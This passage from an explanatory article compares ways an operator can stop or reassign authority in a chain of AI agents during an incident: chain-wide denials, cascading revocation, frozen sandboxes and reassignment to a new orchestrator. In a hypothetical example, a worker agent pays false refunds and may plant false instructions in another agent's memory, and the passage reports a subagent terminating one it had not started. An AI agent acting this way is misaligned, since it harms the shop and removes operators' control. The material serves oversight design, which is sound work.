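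The operator can avoid this by reserving denials for itself, but if the operator is a person who is asleep, W may continue until morning. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that automated oversight systems may need some power to stop agents because these systems can react faster than people. Another option is to let each agent deny only those whose authority came from it. O could then deny W, V and W2, but W could not deny O or Q. This rule might still be too permissive for a shared subagent like S, since W could stop S from working for Q. The operator could require its own approval for denials of shared subagents.

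Abolishing denials would not remove the problem entirely. *When Child Inherits* (2026) reports that one subagent could terminate another it had not started, and proposes requiring their parent to confirm such a termination.

### Denying first and deleting later

The operator can combine methods during an incident, using a chain-wide denial to stop W at once and deciding what to do with the grants after an investigation.

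1. The operator issues a chain-wide denial to W and cancels W's program.
2. The payment service refuses all jobs that depend on W's authority, and every gateway confirms that it is enforcing the denial.
3. The operator lists the grants W made, the jobs it ordered and the agents that used its output.
4. If the alarm was false, the operator removes outdated jobs and any unwanted new grants, then lifts the denial.
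5. If W was at fault, O revokes W's permission with a cascade. The operator keeps the denial until W's identity is permanently out of use.

O's cascading revocation does not affect the grant Q made at 10:30 p.m., so Q has to revoke that one separately. O and Q should both revoke their grants before anyone lifts the denial, or W could make payments until they do.

If V's work turns out to be sound, O can instead revoke W's permission without a cascade. O then becomes the grantor for everyone W authorized, including W2, and should withdraw the grants it does not want to keep.

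The operator can treat W's program similarly. According to Blycha and colleagues, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when a sandbox restarts. Deleting the sandbox prevents a frozen agent from resuming. The operator could keep W's sandbox frozen during the investigation and delete it only once the shop no longer needs W or the evidence inside.

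Denying first works only if someone finishes the investigation. Otherwise the shop accumulates unreviewed dormant grants, along with denials that everyone is afraid to lift. A deadline would help, but W's permission should not return automatically when the deadline passes.

### Choosing a method

A chain-wide denial suits an emergency in which O suspects W but does not yet know what happened. It stops W, V and the midnight batch, but S can continue paying invoices.

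Cascading deletion is better when nobody suspects W and its task is over. W and V no longer need O's authority, and no denial will block Q from using W the next day. Cascading deletion also suits a grant that O should never have made.

A local denial is less suitable for agents than for people. If a company suspends a manager, the staff can judge which of the manager's instructions still make sense, but V might keep working through W's list of false refunds. A local denial makes sense only if V's task does not depend on W's judgement, for example if V only pays refunds that another system has already approved.

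Separate denials stop too much in the example, but they are appropriate if W may have corrupted S. W might have put false instructions in S's memory, and S could then mishandle Q's invoices too. In that case, the operator should stop S completely, even though Q's grant is valid.

When halting an agent would cause too much damage, Blycha and colleagues propose narrowing its authority instead, with the remedies and notice periods agreed in advance by contract. W might keep the right to read complaints but lose the right to pay refunds, or it might be limited to refunds under 20 euros.

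Reassignment is the best choice if the operator replaces O with a new orchestrator, O2, and wants W, V and S to continue. The operator revokes O's permission without a cascade and becomes W's grantor, while W's grants to V and S stay as they are.

But the 1997 rules transfer O's grants to the revoker, not to O's successor, O2, so O2 cannot withdraw W's permission. If O2 authorized W and the operator then deleted its own grant to W with a cascade, V would be stopped, because O2's grant is newer than W's grant to V and cannot support it. So either the operator has to remain W's grantor, or W has to authorize V and S again after O2's grant.

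The operator must also avoid a period in which both O and O2 can spend money. The single-step replacement that Zhu and Wang propose would prevent this. If O had a budget of 1,000 euros and has spent 600, O2 would receive 400.
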